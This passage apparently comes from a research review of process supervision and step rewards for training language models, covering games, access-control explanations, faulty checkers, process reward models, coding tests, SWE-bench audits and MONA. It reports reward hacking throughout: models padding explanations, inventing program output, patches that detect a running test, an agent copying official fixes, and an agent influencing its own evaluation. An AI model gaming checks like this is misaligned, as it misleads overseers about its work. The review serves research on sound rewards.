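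The experiment lacks a more important comparison, with a model trained to imitate the solver. The researchers could have trained one, since a solver that can score every move can also supply a good one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that solver guidance works better than a final win-or-lose signal, but not that rewarding steps is the best way to use a solver.

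The program checks only the move, not the reasoning before it, so a model that opens a safe Minesweeper cell for a bad reason still gets +1. This is process supervision of the game but outcome supervision of the reasoning behind each move, and it can produce false positives on a small scale. None of these experiments scores free-form reasoning. The chess program checks only those claims in the trace that follow a set format, and Ali and colleagues checked the formal half of each step but not the sentence explaining it.

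The models were also small, mostly between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Step scores should help most when a model rarely wins, because the outcome reward then carries little information. A larger model that already won half its games would learn more from outcomes, so the gaps in the table may shrink with scale. Harder boards could widen the gaps again, but only if the solver can still solve them.

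### Beyond the board

Games have the weakest coverage of any domain discussed so far, since hardly any paid work resembles them. Training on them could still be useful if the improvement transferred to other tasks.

There is some evidence that training on games can improve reasoning on other tasks, even without step rewards. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on games using an outcome reward, with a small bonus for correct formatting. The model's accuracy on algebra problems rose from 23.8% to 45.6%, although it fell slightly on abstract visual puzzles written as text. In a separate test on a game left out of training, accuracy rose only from 0% to 3.3%. Since algebra improved much more than game play, the model may have learned something fairly general, such as how to work through a problem and present an answer in the required form.

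Yuan and colleagues tested whether step rewards add to the transfer. They trained four-billion-parameter base models on mathematics alone, on mathematics plus games with outcome rewards, and on mathematics plus games with the solver's scores.

| | Average of 7 reasoning tests | ALFWorld, tasks completed | WebShop, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.47 | 1.3% | 8.3 |
| Mathematics | 49.34 | 11.6% | 21.8 |
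| Mathematics and games, outcome reward | 51.32 | 11.0% | 32.8 |
| Mathematics and games, solver's scores | 52.75 | 16.1% | 42.0 |

Most of the improvement on the reasoning tests came from mathematics. Training with the solver's scores added 1.43 points over training with outcome rewards, and nearly half of that came from one test, the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. With one training run per method, this is weak evidence. The gains were larger on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both require a sequence of actions, as the games do. But no model fully completed more than about 1.3% of the WebShop tasks, so the higher score there reflects partial progress.

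The researchers also tried this scoring method on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation that has no solver. In it, an agent talks to a customer and uses software tools to change bookings or orders. At each point in a conversation, a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, proposed three actions. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, received +1 for matching one of them, 0 for any other valid action and −1 for an invalid one. A program checked whether tool calls matched exactly, and a language model judged whether messages to the customer meant the same thing.

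| Success rate in single attempts | No training | Outcome reward | Expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 23 held-out tasks | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Retail, 53 held-out tasks | 41.5% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Telecom, 114 tasks in an untrained domain | 20.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The expert's guidance helped in the two domains used for training. In the telecom domain, training produced a small gain but made the model less reliable. The share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

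The expert is a much less trustworthy checker than a Sudoku solver. A sensible action scored 0 if it was not among the expert's three suggestions. To limit the expert's mistakes, the researchers trained only on tasks it had solved in all four attempts. They also gave it information a real customer-service agent would not have, including the customer's hidden circumstances, the criteria for success and a reference list of the actions that resolve the case. The step scores therefore depended on knowing the outcome in advance. In a new case with no prepared answer, the expert would have only the conversation and the company's policy, and its suggestions would probably be worse.

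## Access-control rules, and what errors in a step checker do to training

Outside games and formal logic, step checkers make mistakes. Researchers usually can't measure these mistakes during training, because they have nothing more reliable to compare the scores with. One way to measure them is to add a known fault to a copy of an exact checker, train a model on the faulty copy's scores, and record the exact checker's scores separately. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) does this with access-control rules, which are programs that allow or block an action.

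### Reasons that a program can list

Access-control rules decide, for example, whether an AI agent may send an email or whether a user may change a cloud server. Each program in the study checks ten features of a request, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. It then goes through an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a computer can work out the decision for all of them.

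The model receives a request, the full rules and the decision, and has to explain the decision in two to four sentences. The "steps" are the features that the explanation cites as reasons, so, unlike steps in mathematics, they have no order. A pattern-matching program extracts these features from the explanation.

A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. A *minimal sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can test them all and list every minimal sufficient reason for a decision.

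The exact score combines two quantities. *Precision* (P) is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. *Recall* (R) is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, for whichever reason gives the highest share. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision.

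Suppose a program checks two yes-or-no features of each request: whether the destination is external and whether credentials are present. It blocks the request if both are true and allows it otherwise. When the program blocks a request, the only minimal sufficient reason consists of both features. The last column of the table shows the score from a cruder checker, which measures only how far the cited features determine the decision. The score is the share of all requests with the same values for those features that get the same decision.

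| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Exact score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and credentials | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Destination only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Destination, credentials and six others | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Six others only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The third explanation lists the two real reasons among six irrelevant ones. The sufficiency checker still gives it the full score, because adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient.

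Some decisions have more than one minimal sufficient reason. For example, if the destination is internal and there are no credentials, either fact alone guarantees that the program allows the request. An explanation that cites either fact, or both, gets full marks.

### Training on faulty scores

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of faulty checker. Before training, they tested most of them on explanations built from templates, so they knew which features each explanation cited. Some explanations cited the right features, some half of them, some every feature, and some only irrelevant ones. The *selection error* is the probability that a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The outcome-only checker, which checks only whether the decision is right, had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as guessing.

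They then trained Qwen3-4B against each checker for 150 steps, using an algorithm close to GRPO with eight explanations per prompt. The model had already learned from example explanations, and its exact score was 0.731 on 96 requests under rules not used in training. The selection errors below come from a second audit, which used the training rules and covered all seven kinds of fault. Where two final scores are given, they come from two runs.

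| Checker | What is wrong with it | Selection error | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Model judge | A language model extracts the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse features | It cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | It randomly adds or drops cited features | 0.080 | 0.821 |
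| Noise, 15% | The same, more often | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | The same, more often still | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | It ignores the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | It ignores precision | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | It ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |

Training on the exact reward raised the score to 0.871 on average, so the model had room to improve. Training with the sufficiency checker taught the model to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first run, the checker's score reached 0.940 on the 96 requests while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second, whereas training on the exact score brought it below four. The padded explanations used slightly fewer words, so a researcher who watched only for longer text would have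 missed the padding. The recall-only checker had the same effect.

The outcome-only checker failed in a different way. Usually all eight explanations stated the right decision and got the same score, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal. The prompt contains the decision, which makes this less surprising. It also means the result is weak evidence about outcome supervision on problems where the model has to find the answer itself.

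Checkers with outdated rules or coarse features did little harm, although their scores were often wrong. In the first audit, deleting one important rule changed the decision for 10% of all requests but produced a selection error of only 0.042. GRPO compares explanations of the same decision, so a checker can score them all too high or too low and still reward the better ones.

Noise did much more harm at the higher rates. With ten features, a 15% chance of changing each one alters at least one scored feature in about 80% of explanations. The model's final score was about as low as under the sufficiency checker, but the model did not pad its explanations.

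The model judge did no measurable harm, but its task was easy. Claude Haiku only listed the features cited in each explanation, while the program still determined which features mattered. This single run supports using a language model to read explanations, but it is little evidence that a model judge can be trusted to decide whether the reasoning is sound.

### How far the results hold

Arunkumar and colleagues define *damage* as the gap between the final exact scores of a model trained on exact scores and one trained on faulty scores. Much of this is a missed improvement. In the first sufficiency run the damage was 0.204, but the model had lost only 0.064 from its starting score. They fitted a formula to the results:

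$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here, s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps with any learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for *optimistic* checkers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for *pessimistic* ones, which score them too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, very close to the actual figure.

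The researchers devised the formula after those runs, though, and it failed on new ones. When they rewrote the training program and ran it on different hardware, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 from the sufficiency checker, but the actual damage was 0.084. For the outcome-only checker, it predicted 0.389, but the actual damage was 0.033. In ten repetitions with various settings, the sufficiency checker's damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. It was positive every time, and more than two standard errors from zero in seven of the ten. The researchers ruled out several explanations for the smaller effect, including numerical precision and the number of trained parameters. The padding seems fairly well established, at least for these models, but nobody knows what determines how much harm it does.

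All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the hardware. The researchers used one main training recipe, and no person checked the program that extracts the cited features. The preprint cites work from July 2026, so other groups have had little time to test its claims.

Another test covered five real policies from public software libraries, none of which were used in training. The model that had learned to pad cited nearly every feature and got the highest average exact score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on exact scores, though the differences are within the margin of error. About 70% of the features it cited were relevant, so padding lowered its precision only slightly. Even with a checker that calculates F1 without error, someone has to decide whether F1 is the right measure to reward.

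Access-control rules also cover little of the reasoning that people want to supervise, since few decisions depend on a short list of features with known values. Models do seem to have room to improve in this domain, though. In an earlier study by Arunkumar, models from 14 billion parameters up to the strongest available had a precision of about 0.50 to 0.54, so almost half of the features they cited were irrelevant.

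### Process reward models and high scores for bad reasoning

Process reward models (PRMs) can fail in much the same way as the sufficiency checker. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH. In one version, the reward was the product of a PRM's step scores, regardless of the final answer. The PRM scores rose quickly, but the share of right answers barely changed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure because it used only problems that the model had failed before, and the share of right answers on those stayed near zero under every method.

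The results on ordinary tests are clearer:

| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH500, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model | MATH500, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer (GRPO) | 71.1% | 39.8% | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| PRM score | 31.2% | 14.2% | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Final answer, or PRM score if all samples are wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% | – | – |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 92.3% | 62.3% |

The PRM reward badly damaged the small model and hardly affected the larger one. The larger model may be more robust, but the researchers also trained it differently. They updated all the weights of the small model but only a small set of added weights in the larger one, so the larger model may have changed too little to show the harm.

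VeriGate uses final answers whenever the eight sampled solutions include both right and wrong ones. It uses the PRM only if all eight are wrong, because GRPO would then learn nothing from final answers alone. Each step gets credit for its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps, and the algorithm compares this total with the group's average. The paper reports an average relative gain of about 20% for the small model, but mean accuracy over the six tests rose by about three percentage points, mostly because of one test.

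Adding up the later scores could itself encourage padding. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution starts with a total of 9 and a five-step solution starts with 4.5. The method also requires knowing which final answers are right, so it would not work in the domains Ought had in mind.

A PRM reward can still help when final answers provide almost no signal. The small model, when trained only on hard MATH problems, scored 36.4% on MATH500 with the PRM reward and 20.0% with GRPO.

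Other researchers have seen models exploit step scores. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), the score from one PRM reached its maximum within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. Rephrasing a trained model's solutions without changing their reasoning removed about 43% of its gain in PRM score, so that part of the gain came from style. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many small steps when the reward included the average step score. When the reward depended on the number of steps in another way, they put the whole solution into one step. Some models appended a problem they had already solved, and the reward model graded that instead.

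Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding precision to any reward based on recall or sufficiency. This should help but may not be enough. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that resemble human ones. A recall-based reward led the model to write too many critiques. After the researchers switched to an F1-based reward, the model began repeating the same critique later in training. Repeating a feature would not raise the access-control score, because it counts each cited feature only once.

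### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Studies seem to disagree about how much checker errors matter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and treated the results of the supplied tests as correct. For each group of sampled programs, they reversed every test result with probability p. Up to p = 20%, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without reversals. At 30%, it was about two points lower.

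The mathematics explains why the noise did so little. Reversing all the results in a group reverses the sign of every adjusted reward, A, so the average signal is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At p = 20%, the model still gets 60% of the original signal on average, in the right direction. Errors that affected each program or test separately did more harm at a rate of 10%, probably because they scrambled the ranking within a group. Each comparison used only one or two runs.

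The paper's title overstates its results. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Arunkumar and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that noise up to 15% is harmless, but Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish a general threshold.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors that follow a pattern. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and varied the answer checker's errors. Random errors only slowed training, as did some consistent *false negatives* (right answers that the checker rejects). When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

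Consistent *false positives*, or wrong answers that the checker accepts, were worse. A checker that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly" stopped progress early. One that accepted any response containing "python" reduced accuracy almost to zero, because the model learned to write a program and make up its output. "Certainly" did less harm because responses beginning with it still contained mostly sound arithmetic.

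The overall error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, whether too high or too low, caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept such answers on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they had learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

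Random and consistent errors differ because a model can only exploit errors it can trigger. If a checker randomly accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, a right answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. Right answers still earn more as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, and the model can't make random errors in its favor more likely. By contrast, it can reliably trigger the sufficiency checker's error by padding an explanation.

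Whether errors are random or follow a pattern may also explain why studies disagree about which kind does more damage. Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added random false positives and false negatives to training on GSM8K and found that the false negatives did more damage. Egashira and colleagues found that false positives did more damage, but their harmful false positives followed a pattern. The two findings are compatible if a model cannot exploit random false positives, while random false negatives remove some of the few right answers that a weak model produces.

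The studies also report different results with model judges. Plesner and colleagues replaced the software tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and its true score later fell while the judge's scores rose. Each result comes from one run. The smaller judge's failure does not contradict the access-control study, where the model judge was harmless, because predicting what code will do is much harder than listing the features an explanation cites.

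### Testing a checker before training

Measuring a checker's accuracy on a model's current outputs is not enough. Few explanations may be padded at the start of training, so a checker that cannot detect padding looks accurate. Arunkumar and colleagues' audit does better because some of its templates are deliberately padded. A similar audit for another domain could include repeated points, steps split into trivial pieces, and correct but irrelevant material, all of which models have already exploited.

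The audit should record how often the checker ranks a worse trace above a better one, and whether its scores are generally too high or too low. The direction of the scoring error can differ between sets of traces. In the access-control study, the model judge scored explanations too low on average on the templates, but too high on the model's own explanations before training (0.884 instead of 0.731). The researchers had expected padding because of the high scores. The template result turned out to be the better guide, though this was only one case.

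An audit cannot include an exploit that nobody has thought of. Testing a checker on arithmetic solutions in ordinary prose, for example, would not have revealed what happens when it rewards the word "python". Researchers therefore also need some reliable scores during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned late in training to get approval for wrong answers, and supplying the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker at one training step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but they had to use one at every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

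Where true answers don't exist, a second step checker with different weaknesses can give some warning. Agrawal and colleagues scored the same models' solutions to hard problems with both the PRM used in training and the one from *Math-Shepherd*. The model trained on PRM scores alone averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on the *Math-Shepherd* one, while the VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got under 2% of the final answers right, so final-answer accuracy would not have shown the difference.

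An audit still requires a way to tell which traces are better. A program can do this for access-control rules, but in medicine or law experts would have to. The first access-control audit used 60 requests and six types of explanation. Paying experts to grade a set of that size would probably be affordable, even in a domain where labelling enough steps to train a model would cost far too much.

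## Computer programs and tool-using agents

Programming is one of the most widely used and commercially important applications of language models, so it has much better coverage than Sudoku or access-control rules. Its results are also easy to check. A *unit test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. A trainer can reward a model whenever its program passes every test.

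Passing a set of tests is stronger evidence than getting one number right. In the pens trace, two errors cancelled out, but a program whose errors cancel on one input will usually fail on another. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats test results as cleaner labels than final answers to mathematics problems.

The tests check only the program, though, not the reasoning behind it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReCode* that sound reasoning sometimes led to programs that failed because of a small slip, such as a missing import, and that flawed reasoning sometimes led to programs that passed. In a problem about perfect squares, one model's reasoning left out negative numbers, and its program passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough set.

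Tests also need a finished program, because a partial one usually won't run. An exact test of the result therefore doesn't give researchers an exact way to check each step. They have to define a step and find another way to score it.

### Lines, functions, plans and edits

Most lines in a mathematics solution make a claim that a reader can judge, but a line of code such as "else:" makes no claim by itself. A long program can also have hundreds of lines, so researchers have tried judging units larger than a line as well.

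| Unit | What can score it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Line of code | Compiler, rollouts or model judge | Too many steps, few of them meaningful alone |
| Function | Rollouts | Some hard problems need only one function |
| Written plan or reasoning | Trained reward model or model judge | A good plan can lead to a bad program |
| Edit or command by an agent | Tests, error messages or model judge | A useful edit can leave the tests failing |

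Line-by-line feedback works best for errors that a program can locate. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write small web apps. A compiler, a linter (a program that flags suspicious code) and a model judge each attach penalties to particular lines, and each penalty shrinks with distance from its line. A compiler, like the exact checkers for proofs, can't detect whether a valid line was needed.

Code can also check the steps of reasoning written in prose. *The Imitation Game* (2026) generates reasoning problems from programs with several stages and uses those stages to give models partial credit.

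### Functions as steps

*DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) treats each function as a step. The model is prompted to write a main function that sets out the strategy, then helper functions, each with a short description of its purpose. For a shortest-path problem, the model chooses Dijkstra's algorithm in the first step, implements it in the second and builds the graph in the third.

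The step labels come from rollouts and are noisy, so the researchers let the training algorithm adjust them. In each round, the PRM takes a trial training update on the current labels and then scores complete programs, for which test results are available. The algorithm then changes the labels to make those scores more accurate. The corrected labels still contain information only about how a function affects the test results.

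The PRM learned from 601 competitive programming problems published before August 2024. For the evaluation, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote four programs for each of 131 problems published after 1 February 2025, and the PRM chose one. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of problems solved:

| Selection method | Easy (31) | Medium (39) | Hard (61) | Total (131) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
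| None (one program) | 31 | 35 | 35 | 101 (77.1%) |
| ORM | 31 | 35 | 38 | 104 (79.4%) |
| PRM, uncorrected labels | 31 | 36 | 38 | 105 (80.2%) |
| PRM, corrected labels | 31 | 36 | 39 | 106 (80.9%) |

The PRM solved two more problems than the ORM, and correcting the labels led to one more being solved. These differences are too small to show that functions are a good unit or that the correction works.

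*FunPRM*, a later paper by the same group, provides better evidence. It repeats these headline scores exactly, although it describes eight candidates per problem instead of four and a larger PRM, so it is unclear which set-up produced them. But it also tests four other models on 454 problems from the same source:

| Model writing the programs | One program | ORM | PRM, lines as steps | PRM, functions as steps |
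|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 28.4% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.9% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.6% |

The function-based PRM also beat the ORM for all four models on a second benchmark, BigCodeBench, but by only 0.7 to 4.2 points. It is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the choice of unit, because other researchers built the line-based PRM from different data. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prompt that asks for functions, which turned their PRM into an ORM, it solved about one fewer of 131 problems.

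Both papers average the step scores, which may discard useful information from the PRM. Each score estimates the chance that the program so far will lead to a correct one, and the last score covers the whole program. If a program's three functions score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the finished program is probably wrong by the PRM's estimate. Yet its average of 0.63 ranks it above a program that scores 0.6 on every function.

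### Rewarding reasoning only when the program passes

*ReCode*, previously called Posterior-GRPO, scores the reasoning that comes before the program. To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems. The same model then wrote improved versions and deliberately flawed ones, with flaws such as a factual error or a missing logical step. The reward model learned to score the better version of each pair higher.

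During reinforcement learning, a response earns 1 point for correct formatting and 1 point if its program passes every test. The reasoning score, between 0 and 1, is added only if the program passes. The table compares this reward with one that always adds the reasoning score, for correctly formatted responses.

| Program | Reasoning score | Total if always added | Total under ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
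| Fails | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Passes | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Passes | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

ReCode rewards reasoning only when the program passes. Without this condition, a failing program with reasoning that the reward model scores highly would get as much reward as a working program with poor reasoning. ReCode also keeps a training signal when every program in a GRPO group passes, because the reasoning scores still differ.

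Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,000 problems. Its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 54.9% with rewards for format and passing tests alone, and to 58.5% with ReCode. On LiveCodeBench, the source of the problems in the previous experiments, the model's scores correspond to 39 of 166 problems solved with format and test rewards alone and 46 with ReCode. The model trained with ReCode also used 23.4% fewer tokens there. ReCode had a similar benefit in a shorter experiment with Qwen3-4B.

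When the researchers always added the reasoning score, it rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the programs stopped improving. The same reward hacking appeared in mathematics when PRMs were the only reward. Under ReCode, the reasoning score rose slowly and stayed moderate.

The reward model is not very accurate at judging reasoning. On 219 pairs that two of the researchers checked by hand, it picked the sounder reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may still have helped because the model being trained can't benefit from the reward model's mistakes unless it also writes a working program. But the main results measure only whether the programs work, so they don't establish that the reasoning became sounder. Like VeriGate, the method needs a reliable check on outcomes.

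### From mathematics to code

Labelled reasoning steps are much easier to find in mathematics than in programming, so it would be useful if a PRM trained on mathematics also worked on code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two PRMs from the same 72-billion-parameter model. One learned from PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data, after the researchers removed steps on which different labelling models disagreed. The other learned from reasoning and programs for coding problems, labelled by a language model. They used 400,000 examples from each dataset to keep the comparison fair.

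Each PRM then selected among programs by three models. The table averages the results over four programming benchmarks.

| Model writing the programs | No selection | PRM trained on code | PRM trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

The mathematics PRM did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. Training on code apparently gave no advantage, even for judging code.

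This could mean that the PRM learned something general about sound reasoning, but there are less interesting explanations. Some of the improvement may come from the 72-billion-parameter model's existing knowledge of programming, which was already extensive, because the experiment did not include a version of the model without PRM training. The labels for the code data may also have been worse. Finally, the PRM gave higher scores to responses in which the model stopped to reconsider, a habit that may be more common in correct responses in both domains without making any particular step valid.

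Selection is also easier than training. *The Imitation Game* used two PRMs trained only on mathematics to provide rewards for reinforcement learning on varied reasoning tasks. It argues that training PRMs only on mathematics limits how useful their scores can be in other domains.

### How reliable the tests are

In all of these experiments, a program counts as correct if it passes the tests. This is fairly safe for short competition problems with many tests, but less safe for changes to real software.

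The best-known benchmark for such changes is SWE-bench. Each task gives a model an open-source Python project and an *issue* (a bug report or feature request), and asks for a *patch* that resolves it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed along with their own fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something else. In 2024, OpenAI selected 500 of the better tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

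In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), whose title means "Why SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure frontier coding ability", describes an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). In at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a particular implementation or a feature that the issue never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed. But even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

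Tests in training tasks can also reject correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Language models looked for test conditions that might be too strict, then wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the official fix on those conditions. The audit found that the tests could reject a correct patch in 1,091 tasks, or 48%.

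Tests can also accept wrong patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without resolving the issue. One successful patch detected when a particular test was running and changed its behaviour only then. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 tasks (28.6%) seemed to accept a wrong patch, but in three of these every passing patch was the official fix, so the corrected rate was 22.4%. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised it to 57.8%.

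These rates count any difference in behaviour from the official fix, and some differences are harmless. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs described in the issue, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attackers were also trying to cheat, so the figures measure how easily a model could exploit the tests, not how often models do so.

For ordinary behaviour, Rajan examined 873 passing solutions from the training data of an open coding agent. A model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and two other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked the labels. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in *SWE-ABS*. Their stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one example, the fix had to convert a password to text, but the original test used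 only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes, and the researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks because those tests required details of the official fix.

Lenient tests are a checker error that a model can learn to exploit, but there is still little evidence that they harm training. Rajan cites one preregistered experiment on short Python problems in which lenient tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems.

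Passing good tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is acceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or having poor code quality.

Tests also cannot detect how an agent found its solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of a harder benchmark, reports that a leading model copied official solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of these tasks. The copied patches were correct, so only the record of the agent's actions could reveal the copying.

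### Why an agent's action is hard to grade

An *agent* is a model that takes actions over several turns, such as searching, running commands or editing files, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. These actions look like natural steps because software records each one, but what makes an action correct is much less clear.

The value of an agent's action depends on what the agent knew and what else it could have done, whereas an arithmetic step such as 3 × 12 = 38 is false regardless of what follows. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a crash. It runs the program, which fails but produces the error message the agent needed. It then opens a file that turns out to be irrelevant. Opening the file was reasonable if the error message pointed there, but wasteful if the agent had already ruled it out. Another agent might fix the bug without opening that file at all.

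Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a preprint from the company CoreThink AI, notes that a program can check exactly whether a tool call has the right form and whether a sequence of actions respects the dependencies between them. Whether the agent chose the right tool or covered everything the user asked for depends on meaning, which is hard to capture fully in formal rules. Mathematics has the same gap between valid and promising steps, but agent work depends much more on the part that has no exact check.

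One alternative is to judge an action by what follows it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model judge each action and the response to it, such as a user's reply, a command's output or a change on the screen. The judge votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority becomes the step's score. A user who repeats a request is probably dissatisfied, and a passing test is a good sign. The response can also explain what to change, such as a user's complaint that the agent should have checked a file first. The method turns such comments into hints for further training.

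This provides plenty of feedback without human labels, but the judge has to interpret it. A rule that punished error messages would punish the agent for reproducing the crash. The score also depends on the action's consequences, so it partly measures the outcome of a single step. The customer-service trial on τ²-bench had a related weakness, because the expert that scored the actions already knew the criteria for success.

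### Rewarding foresight instead of consequences

For some safety researchers, the purpose of process supervision is to keep consequences out of the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of present and future rewards. If $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the action, the total is

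$$r(s_i,a_i)+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)$$

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count less. MONA drops the sum and replaces it with an overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones that look sensible to the overseer.

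The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through two or more actions that would not have earned it separately. Scoring each step doesn't prevent this by itself, because if the reward for step 2 also trains step 1, the agent can learn to use step 1 to make cheating on step 2 easier.

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments, each with a different kind of hack.

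| Environment | What the agent does | Failure it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Writes tests, then a program to pass them | The agent influences its own evaluation |
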